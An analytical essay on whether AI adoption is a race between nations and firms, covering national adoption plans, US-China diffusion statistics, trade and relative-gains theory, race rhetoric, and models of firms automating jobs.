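The calculation probably exaggerates the danger for most of the economy. A model's usefulness to a hospital or a building site can't keep doubling every two months, because the tasks AI doesn't help with soon take up most of the time. This is why the software firm could never work more than 43 per cent faster. The model race could matter far more in activities that one organisation can carry out largely by computer, such as cyberattacks or AI research. In these, a government or company could use a better model to great effect before anyone else in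 the country had adopted it.

This is one reason not to treat AI competition as a single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between the United States and China, including separate races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to bring it into national security organisations. A country could lead in some and trail in others, and the calculation suggests that which matters most depends on the speed of progress.

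### National adoption programmes

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the administration was treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. That view is much closer to leading-sector theory than to Ding's theory. But parts of the plan concern adoption. The administration criticised slow uptake in large, established organisations and proposed test sites where firms could try AI under relaxed rules. It also proposed AI training for workers, and access to language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. It set no target for how much of the economy should use AI.

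A month later, in August 2025, China set numerical targets in its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* article, notes that it is unclear what this measures. It could be the share of people who use such products, of firms that have bought one, or of new phones that come with an assistant installed. If it is the share of phones, China could meet the targets without changing how anyone works. Such a vague target also gives local officials an incentive to count whatever is easiest to increase.

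Governments elsewhere have put more weight on skills, though with different methods:

- **Britain** adopted its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, with a "scan, pilot, scale" approach to public services, and a year later raised its goal for AI training to 10 million workers by 2030.
- **The European Union** launched its Apply AI strategy in October 2025 with about €1 billion for use in industry and public services. Its older target is for 75 per cent of firms to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030, so a firm can count towards it without using AI at all.
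- **South Korea** set up a National AI Strategy Committee across its ministries in September 2025 and planned more AI-focused science high schools outside the capital region. Its AI Basic Act, which combines support for the industry with regulation, took effect in January 2026.
- **Estonia** began its AI Leap programme in September 2025 by offering AI tools and training to about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers, and planned to extend it to vocational schools in 2026.

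Estonia's programme is perhaps the closest to Ding's advice, because it starts with the people who will later have to apply the technology. It is also the least likely to show up in economic statistics soon.

South Korea shows how hard it is to tell whether such policies work. Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age Koreans using generative AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 per cent between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest gain of any country in its data. Microsoft credits government policy, better models and a craze for cartoon-style images. On a Korean university entrance test, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The image craze began in April, before the government's main steps of that year, and the planned schools can't have taught anyone yet. Most of the rise may therefore have had little to do with policy.

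### Who is ahead

Microsoft measures diffusion as the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given half-year. It starts with data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

| Country | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% |
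| France | 40.9% | 44.0% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% |
| India | 14.2% | 15.7% |

The United States, which builds most of the leading models, came 24th. This supports Ding's point that inventing a technology and spreading it are different achievements. But a small country such as the United Arab Emirates can have an excellent adoption rate and still lack the economic weight to change the balance of power. Ding's theory concerns countries that are already large.

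#### People

Microsoft estimates that a much larger share of working-age people use AI in the United States than in China, but China has more users in total. Its working-age population is more than four times America's, so Microsoft's percentages imply roughly 160 million users in China and 60 million in the United States. The share is a better measure of how habitual AI use has become in a society, while a company looking for customers or product feedback may care more about the total.

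The official Chinese figure is much higher than Microsoft's. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, while Microsoft gives 15.4 per cent for the same half-year. The choice of population can't explain the gap, because dividing the official count by the smaller working-age population would widen it.

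Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low. Most Chinese users reach domestic chatbots through their phones, where Microsoft's products collect little data, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot alone had about 380 million monthly users by late 2026, more than twice the total Microsoft's figure implied for the whole country a year or so earlier. The official figure may be too high if it counts people who tried a chatbot once, and the Chinese government has an interest in showing that its policy works. China's true share could easily be above America's 28 per cent, but neither source is enough to confirm this.

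#### Firms

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that about 18 per cent of American firms did at the end of 2025, and the share has risen a little since. These figures don't show that Europe is ahead, because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which make up most American firms, and the two surveys ask different questions.

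The wording of a survey question alone can nearly double the measured share of firms that use AI. Until late 2025 the US Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. When it asked about use in any business function, which includes marketing and accounts, the share rose to about 17 per cent.

Neither agency surveys China, so comparisons between China and the United States rely on private polls. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites several. In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey of March 2025 found that AI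 use was about equally widespread in Greater China and North America.

The SAS survey's figure of 65 per cent for American organisations is several times the Census Bureau's figure for any year. SAS polled decision-makers responsible for AI or data, who tend to work at organisations that already use AI. If the Chinese sample was tilted further towards large or technically advanced firms than the American one, China's 18-point lead could disappear.

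#### Depth of use

The number of adopters is weak evidence of whether they have reorganised their work, as Ding's theory requires. In autumn 2026 an article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval summarised in Russian, challenged the common view that China is winning the race to adopt AI. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, had said in October that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. The article gives two examples of enthusiasm that faded. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in early 2025, many state firms and hospitals announced that they had adopted it, but often they had bought a stand-alone machine with the model installed and not connected it to their other software. Security flaws and weak performance then limited the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that caused similar excitement in January 2026.

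Hospitals illustrate the article's explanation. Many small Chinese hospitals that tried DeepSeek lacked an information system that could gather the data the model needed, and some still kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records, so a hospital can add AI to software it already runs. American firms are also more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's.

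The article's other evidence closely follows Ding's approach. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many joint university-company AI papers as Chinese researchers. In 2023 and 2024, 150 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 38 in China. Ding had similarly argued in the China Leadership Monitor that people who look mainly at innovation overrate China's AI capabilities.

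These are good reasons to expect deeper adoption in the United States, but most of them concern the conditions for adopting AI rather than its actual use. They show that America is ahead in using AI only if we assume that these conditions determine who uses it. Some of the data are also old, such as the article's cloud index, which dates from 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Chinese firms might also skip a generation of office software and go straight to AI, as many Chinese shoppers skipped credit cards.

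China, however, installs industrial robots at nearly nine times the American rate, according to Futurism's account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Wang also thinks China is better at integrating AI into the rest of its economy. But part of the difference in robots arises because China has far more factory workers than the United States, and many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement without any AI. A country's rank therefore depends partly on whether the measure is robots, which favours manufacturing economies, or cloud software, which favours economies with more office work.

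People also disagree about what the two countries use AI for. In June 2026 the Chinese digital-content company COL Group told investors that short dramas and other video generation used 55 per cent of China's AI tokens, the small units of data that models process, while software development used 15 per cent. Another figure circulated for the United States, where coding, research and business automation supposedly used 58 per cent. Qian recounts in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* that some Chinese commentators concluded their country was using gunpowder to make fireworks while America made weapons.

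ByteDance replied that video took only about 10 per cent of its own computing capacity. Both figures could be right, since ByteDance's covers one company rather than the whole country, and computing capacity rather than tokens. Neither is a good measure of economic value, because a few seconds of video can use far more tokens than a page of text that saves an engineer a day's work.

#### What follows from the disagreement

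China probably has many more AI users and certainly has more robots, while the United States seems better equipped to build AI into offices and hospitals. None of the rankings measures how much more each economy produces because of AI, which is what matters for Ding's theory. Even a 2026 figure for that would cover only the first few years of a process he expects to last for decades.

A government that wants a reason to hurry can find a ranking in which it is behind. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about China's advantage are based on its government's ambitions rather than its achievements. An adoption target for 2030 is an obvious example of such an ambition. Washington has made this kind of error before. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated from the capacity of Soviet factories that Moscow would have 500 intercontinental missiles by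 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The estimate was wrong, but Washington had already sped up its own missile programme by the time this became clear.

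## The case against treating adoption as a contest between nations

Soviet missiles, however many there were, threatened Americans, but it is much less clear that one country's use of AI harms another.

### Countries and companies

The fear of losing to Japan lasted into the early 1990s, when President Clinton said each nation was "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". In *Competitiveness*, the American economist Paul Krugman (1994) rejected the comparison. Countries do not go out of business, as a company does when it can't pay its workers and suppliers. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's employees, so Pepsi's success tends to come at Coca-Cola's expense. But large economies are each other's main customers and suppliers. When Japanese factories become more productive, Japanese wages rise, and Americans can buy better or cheaper goods.

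Krugman accepted that foreign success could hurt a country in one way, by forcing it to cut its export prices while its imports cost as much as before. Its purchasing power would then grow more slowly than its output. He found that US output per hour grew by 1.85 per cent a year between 1959 and 1973, and purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. Between 1973 and 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Weaker productivity growth at home explained 91 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth. He found much the same in Europe and Japan.

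The effect is usually modest. Suppose two countries, North and South, each have a national income of 100. Over ten years, AI raises North's income to 120 and South's to 150. South has gained more, but North is still a fifth richer than before. Suppose South's growth then makes North's exports 10 per cent cheaper relative to its imports. If North exports a tenth of its output, as the United States did when Krugman wrote, it loses 1.2 and ends with 118.8. If it exports half, it loses 6 and ends with 114.

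A country could do much worse if foreign AI replaced its main export. The Philippines earns a lot from answering calls for American companies. If those companies automate their customer service, the work disappears even if Filipino firms adopt AI quickly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thought Krugman was dangerously complacent. ITIF (2011) argued that refusing to believe you are in a race is a sure sign that you will lose it, and pointed to ten million lost manufacturing jobs, 10 per cent unemployment and a bad trade balance. But unemployment was that high mainly because of the 2008 financial crisis. The lost factory jobs are better evidence, since national income can rise while particular towns suffer heavy losses. Krugman's figures are averages, so they can't rule this out.

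Politicians may also mean less by such language than Krugman assumed. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, a later journal article, argues that policymakers never understood competitiveness in quite the way he described. A minister who promises to win the AI race might only want local firms to become more productive. One test would be whether she let a neighbouring country copy her hospitals' AI methods, since she would have no reason to refuse if she only wanted productivity.

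### When a rival's gain is a threat

Krugman conceded that countries always compete for status and power, and that those that grow faster rise in political rank. He considered this separate from living standards, but relative power may matter most to a defence ministry. If North and South both spend 3 per cent of their income on their armed forces, their budgets start at 3 each and rise to 3.6 and 4.5 respectively. North can spend more than before, but its budget is now 20 per cent smaller than South's.

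An advantage measured against a rival is called a relative gain. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that liberal theorists had misunderstood how the lack of any authority above states discourages cooperation between them. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he wrote that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when it would gain a great deal itself.

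Whether a state refuses depends on how much it minds the other's gain. Suppose the growth in the example comes from an agreement to share AI methods, so that North gains 20 and South gains 50. If North subtracts a fraction *r* of South's gain from its own, the agreement is worth

20 − 50*r*

to North. It accepts if *r* is below 0.4 and refuses if *r* is higher. At *r* = 0.5, North would give up a fifth of its starting income to keep South from gaining half of South's.

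*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that this obstacle is serious between two states but much weaker among several. In a simplified version, North compares itself with the average of five rivals, and only South gains from the agreement. The rivals' average gain is therefore 10, so the agreement is worth 20 − 10*r* to North, which is positive even if *r* is 1. Also, if North refused, South could make the same agreement with one of the other four rivals.

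*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to a fixed preference. A state has good reason to worry about a rival's extra income if the rival could use it to attack successfully, but less reason if war would ruin both. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, draws on Powell to argue that the old debate treated this concern as a cause, when it is an effect of how secure a state is.

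Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the matter without settling it. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons to fear a rival's gains. Snidal answered with another proof of his central result.

In AI, the United States and China come close to the two-state case, where even Snidal expected concern over relative gains to hinder cooperation. But both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely use a larger economy to conquer the other. By Powell's reasoning, the United States should worry about Chinese AI that could weaken American defences, and much less about Chinese AI that improves harvests.

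A country can also be harmed by relying on a rival's technology, because the rival can cut off the supply. The United States has done this to China with chips. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to Congress by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, describes how Washington stopped TSMC of Taiwan from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, then restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and 2023. China responded by trying to build almost the whole chip supply chain at home. Before 2023 the American company Nvidia held 90 per cent or more of China's AI chip market, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent.

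European officials now fear similar treatment. In Brookings' 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, the former White House official R. David Edelman said this was the main conversation he heard at that year's Munich Security Conference. Europeans were asking what would happen if Washington cut off the American AI their companies had come to depend on. Many were also uneasy about Chinese systems.

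This is a good reason to have a second supplier, or to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. But it is a poor reason to adopt AI quickly, because the faster a country's banks and hospitals build their work around a foreign company's model, the more power that company's government has to threaten them.

### A race without a finish line

At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump said America would win it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) objected that nobody had said what winning would mean. Building an atomic bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the moon were clear goals, and even those victories did not last. After the moon landings, both superpowers gave up for decades on sending people further into space.

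Many people at American AI companies would call artificial general intelligence (AGI) the finish line. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but definitions vary among companies and experts. Edelman told Brookings that nobody would be notified on the day AGI arrived, and that some form of it arguably already existed.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, expects countries to keep racing without anyone winning. In an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, he compared AI companies to carmakers that keep raising their cars' top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about this, but almost everyone else would be happy with 100. He thinks the best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage and some research, while a growing share of users can manage with a far worse one.

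Furman also doubts that an early lead will lock in customers as it did for social networks. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone can use Claude while her friends use ChatGPT, and so far she can switch fairly easily. Countries also copy each other, and he expects the United States to learn from China and China from the United States.

But a contest can reward speed even if it has no finish line. A company that is always six months ahead can charge more every year, and a country may keep an early advantage if others build around its products. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told an Axios event that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world". Edelman gives the example of 5G, the mobile network standard, a race he says the United States lost through a combination of standard-setting, manufacturing and too little investment at the time. It later built widespread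 5G networks, but still depended on hardware made elsewhere.

Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The spread of these exports might seem to support Lehane, and it already contradicts Axios's 2025 prediction that differences of language and culture would stop the United States and its allies from ever just switching to Chinese suppliers. But it doesn't show that the lead will last. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen as fast, capable and cheap, and the company could switch to another model with the same qualities.

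The argument that an early lead in adoption matters is stronger for robots. As Chan explained to Brookings, a factory that uses robots produces data on how they perform. Their makers use the data to build better robots, which more factories then buy. China has the largest manufacturing industry and the strongest supply of robot parts, so it can repeat this cycle more often than other countries. A country that started late would lack both the data and the parts. But nobody has measured how large this advantage is, and Chan testified that two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, are widely regarded as leaders in self-driving cars.

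In cybersecurity, a lead of weeks could matter. Whoever first finds a flaw in widely used software can repair it or attack through it. Chan worries that China might be the first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding such flaws, and might test it on American defences. Edelman thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers, because so many organisations have no expert to check their code. But only organisations that use AI for defence would benefit, so slow adopters do put themselves at risk here.

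### Who gains from talk of a race

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that America "must win the AI war". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American companies had been making similar arguments for years, often with something to gain:

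- **Regulation.** In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was there to answer for Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal.
- **Contracts.** Wang told a House subcommittee that the country quickest and best at bringing new technology into warfare would win. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
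- **Investment.** In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a huge build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund that invests largely in chips, data centres and energy companies. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

The idea of a race has been used to support opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restricting chip exports, and the Trump administration used it to justify loosening rules at home. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. The article is itself part of this argument, as it draws on a paper that its author was writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long criticised race rhetoric.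 Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research organisations that the article says influenced Biden's policy.

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Such talk could discourage careful work on safety, make cooperation look naive and bring about the rivalry it described. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this criticism to claims that the United States and China were racing towards AGI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that talk of a race makes many people in the American government and AI industry unwilling even to consider cooperating with China.

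Wendt (1992) offered an older theory of how words could have this effect. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, he argued that states respond to what they think another state's power means, as well as to the power itself. For example, British missiles worried American officials far less than Soviet ones did. States learn whom to fear by dealing with each other, so treating a country as a threat can help to turn it into an enemy. With AI, American officials might describe Chinese progress as a threat and restrict exports. Chinese officials might then conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, and spend more on its own technology. American officials might in turn cite that spending as proof that they were right.

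Chips fit this pattern only partly. China founded its two largest chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. These efforts began before the American restrictions, though Chan says the restrictions pushed them "into high gear". Edelman asks whether the restrictions helped economic nationalists in Beijing win support for such costly investment, but says we may never know.

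#### Whether China is in the same race

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. He told Brookings that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Spending partly supports this. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

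These figures are weaker evidence of what China wants than they appear, because they also reflect what its resources allow. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about AGI and might pursue it harder with more computing power, and Beijing could also change its mind.

Chan's argument, if correct, undermines the claim that both countries are racing to build the most capable model, but they could still be racing to use AI. He says Beijing wants wide adoption. Krugman's argument implies that Chinese schools and clinics can use as much AI as they like without making Americans poorer. But Beijing's plans also cover robots for export, independence from American chips and military uses, in which one side's gain can harm the other.

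American companies have a motive to exaggerate the rivalry, but they did not invent it. In its 2017 national AI plan, China called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to lead the world by 2030. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. In recordings played by Brookings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he wants to keep the American lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Edelman thinks the idea of a race has deeper political and economic roots in China, while American officials more often use it to justify policies after the fact. None of this contradicts Wendt, who accepted that states do compete and disputed only that they have to.

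### Where the national view fits

The idea of a contest between nations fits some uses of AI much better than others.

| Use of AI | Does a rival's lead do harm? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, schools and farms | Hardly ever | Others can copy the methods, and one country's gain takes nothing from the rest |
| Ordinary office work | Rarely | Most gains stay at home or reach trading partners as lower prices |
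| Software exports | Sometimes | The seller earns more, but customers can often switch |
| Robots and communications networks | Often | Data, parts and shared standards can keep an early leader ahead |
| Cyberattack and espionage | Yes | A lead of weeks can decide whether an attack succeeds |
| Military operations | Yes | One side's advantage directly reduces the other's security |

General productivity is the hardest case to classify. It does no direct harm to other countries, but Ding argues that it can change the balance of power over decades. A government that cares about power therefore has a reason to want AI throughout its economy eventually, but much less reason to want it there this year.

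Suppose good use of AI adds about 1 percentage point to an economy's annual growth. Starting a year after a rival would leave a country's economy about 1 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, while buying AI immediately but never reorganising work, and so missing the extra growth for twenty years, would leave it about 18 per cent smaller. A finance ministry could therefore spend the first year on training and trials with little loss to the economy, as long as firms used AI better afterwards.

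## Why firms adopt AI when rivals do

A country can spend a year on training and trials without losing much, but a firm may lose customers in that time. Fear of losing them is only one reason firms in an industry tend to adopt AI together.

### Four reasons to adopt

The simplest reason is that AI is profitable for a firm whether or not its rivals use it. A haulier that plans its routes with AI saves fuel even if no other haulier does. Many firms may adopt AI in the same year just because the software became good or cheap enough that year. If so, firms without competitors, such as a town's only water company, would probably adopt it about as quickly as firms with many, and a haulier would probably keep its plans to adopt AI after hearing that a rival had cancelled its own.

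Firms also adopt because early adopters can take customers from late ones. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modelled two firms choosing when to adopt a cost-cutting technology. The first to adopt can profit substantially at the other's expense, but a firm that waits may pay less to buy and install the technology. In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum showed that even identical, fully informed firms adopt one after another if each adoption makes the technology less valuable to the next firm. A late adopter may therefore have waited for a lower price because others had already taken the largest gains, and not because it was slow or badly run.

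In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms respond to each other, which can start a race. Suppose two hotel chains would both do best to install an AI booking system three years from now, when it will be cheap. If one plans to wait until then, the other can install it a month earlier and take some of its guests. The first chain can foresee this and plan to move a month earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until the extra cost of hurrying cancels the benefit of being first.

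But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the benefit of moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together, which is better for both than racing. So whether firms race depends on how long customers stay with the firm that gets them first. A hotel guest can switch chains on her next trip, but a company that moves its payroll to a new supplier may stay for ten years. Evidence for this mechanism would be late adopters that lost customers to early ones and did not win them back after catching up.

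Managers may also copy other firms because they can't judge the technology themselves. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and competitive bandwagons*, modelled how managers do this for fear of looking different from the many firms that have adopted an innovation, or of performing below average if those firms profit from it. In their simulations, any innovation with ambiguous returns could spread this way.

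In a group of ten law firms, the first might buy an AI tool because a partner likes it, the second once one firm has it, the third once two have it, and so on until all ten own it. If the third firm had waited for one more adopter, only two would have bought the tool. Neither outcome is much evidence of whether the tool works. A later extension of this threshold model, *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, found that bandwagons occur even when firms hear about others' unprofitable experiences.

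We can tell imitation from competition for customers by how each new adopter affects the firms that haven't adopted the technology. In Reinganum's model, each new adopter makes the technology less attractive to them, while in a bandwagon it makes them more eager to adopt. We would also expect imitators to copy prominent firms that aren't their competitors, and often to abandon or neglect what they bought. The Chinese hospitals that bought DeepSeek machines and never connected them to their other software may be an example of imitation.

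Finally, a company may adopt AI because its investors or board reward visible adoption. If so, announcements should outpace actual use, and share prices should rise when adoption is announced, before any results are available. Listed companies should also publicize their use of AI more than similar private companies do.

### What executives say

IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Sixty-four per cent said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value of those technologies, but only 37 per cent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". At least 27 per cent therefore reported investing this way without agreeing that it is better to be fast and wrong, and they may be investing sooner than they would like.

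IBM, which sells AI and advice on how to use it, paid for the survey. Its vice chairman writes in the foreword that leaders who don't use AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". The question was also about "some technologies", not only AI, and left open what the executives feared, which could have been lost customers, embarrassment or an impatient board. A better question would be whether they would have invested if all their rivals had agreed to wait.

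The figure was similar in different places, at 62 per cent in Britain and Ireland, according to IBM's *2025 CEO study* (2025), and 69 per cent in India, according to IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*. In Britain and Ireland, 66 per cent of CEOs also felt they had to take more risks than their rivals to stay ahead. Competing firms can't all take more risks than each other, and each firm that tries raises the level of risk the others have to exceed.

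Disappointing results have not stopped adoption. The executives in the 2025 survey said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. When IBM (2026) surveyed another 2,000 executives a year later, 10 per cent said advanced AI was mainly driving growth, whereas 49 per cent had expected this two years earlier, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). In a separate IBM survey of technology chiefs, 80 per cent said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, but only 11 per cent felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected within a year. This pattern is consistent with firms copying one another, but also with a sound investment that takes years to pay off, as electric motors did.

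There is some evidence that firms adopt AI for show. In *Chief AI Officers solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), another IBM study, 26 per cent of organisations had a chief AI officer, and 68 per cent of those officers started projects even when they couldn't assess the impact. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026), 76 per cent of organisations had one, though differences between the samples may explain part of the increase. Creating a new title takes little effort and is easy for investors to see, but a company that was seriously reorganising its work around AI would also want someone in charge.

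In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more staff. Later that month Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar rule. His reasons favored being first rather than copying others. He said the company would accept small losses of quality to avoid moving slowly and missing its chance, and compared the decision to its early bet on mobile phones.

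*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites two other companies that have announced job cuts. Salesforce's chief executive said in 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 jobs because, with AI, "I need less heads". In February 2026 the payments company Block said it was laying off about 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce. Such statements are weak evidence of what AI can do, since a company may prefer to credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

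### When every firm cuts staff

Falk and Tsoukalas built a model of what happens when a whole industry replaces staff with AI.

1. Each firm can have a person or an AI do each task. The AI is cheaper, and the firm keeps the whole saving.
2. People who lose their jobs have less to spend, so all the firms in the industry sell less.
3. If there are *N* equal firms, the one that cut the job bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales.
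4. Each firm automates until the cost of fitting AI into one more task equals the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop sooner.

Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the industry's lost sales per task, and *k* a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Then the share of tasks that firms automate is

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k* if each decides alone, and (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* if they decide together.

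This example uses the values behind one of the paper's charts, with the wage for a task set at $100. The AI costs $30, so the firm saves $70. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost pay from new work or benefits, which leaves them $70 worse off for each automated task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales, or $5 for each of its seven firms. The cost of fitting AI into one more task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A firm deciding on its own stops automating when this cost reaches $65 ($70 minus $5), whereas the seven deciding together would stop at $35 ($70 minus $35).

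| | Each firm decides alone | Firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 65% | 35% |
| Extra profit per task, compared with no AI | $1.60 | $6.10 |
| Workers' income per task, including new jobs and benefits | $54.50 | $75.50 |

Both owners and workers do worse when the firms decide separately. A firm that stopped at 35 per cent while the other six went on to 65 would do worse still, ending up $2.90 per task below where it was before AI. The gap widens as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it bears all the lost sales.

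Falk and Tsoukalas call the competition to automate an arms race, although the firms in their basic model do not react to each other. Each would automate 65 per cent of its tasks even if it knew that the others would automate none, because automation is profitable whatever rivals do. The harm arises because each firm ignores the sales that the others lose when it automates.

In an extension of the model, where an AI also produces more per task than a person, a firm can take sales from its rivals by automating further. If all of them do so, none gains market share. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that customers would get more goods for their money, a benefit their measure of profits and wages leaves out.

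#### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

The lost sales depend on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recovered all of it, the firms would automate as much acting separately as they would acting together. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, competing firms would automate too little.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent had new work, about the same share as in the survey two years before. If everyone with new work earned their old pay and the rest had no income, the industry would lose $17 in sales per automated task rather than $35. Each firm would then automate about 68 per cent of its tasks, compared with 53 per cent if the firms decided together. This gap of 15 percentage points is half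 the 30-point gap without that re-employment income.

This is probably too optimistic about pay. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, only about 49 per cent earned as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey. But some had been out of work for only a few weeks, and others received benefits. The survey also covers job losses from every cause, so it can't show what would happen if AI replaced much of an occupation at once. In the information industry, re-employment rose to 76.8 per cent.

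#### Whether spending falls

Workers probably don't spend half their income on their own industry's products. A call-centre worker, for example, buys almost nothing from other call centres. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-industry model understates the problem, because in a real economy layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But in that case, most of the firms that lose sales don't compete with the firm that cut the jobs.

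Owners also spend some of their extra profits. If they spent half of those profits on the industry's products, each firm in the example would automate about 61 per cent of its tasks instead of 65, still well above 35.

A bigger omission is the central bank. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which automation can likewise depress spending, because workers spend all their income and owners save much of theirs. In this model, workers' share of national income equals the share of tasks they still perform. If that share fell from 60 to 50 per cent, output would have to grow by a fifth for workers' total income to stay the same. The economy can fall into a slump if policy doesn't respond. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, firms invest more, output booms, and workers eventually spend more than before.

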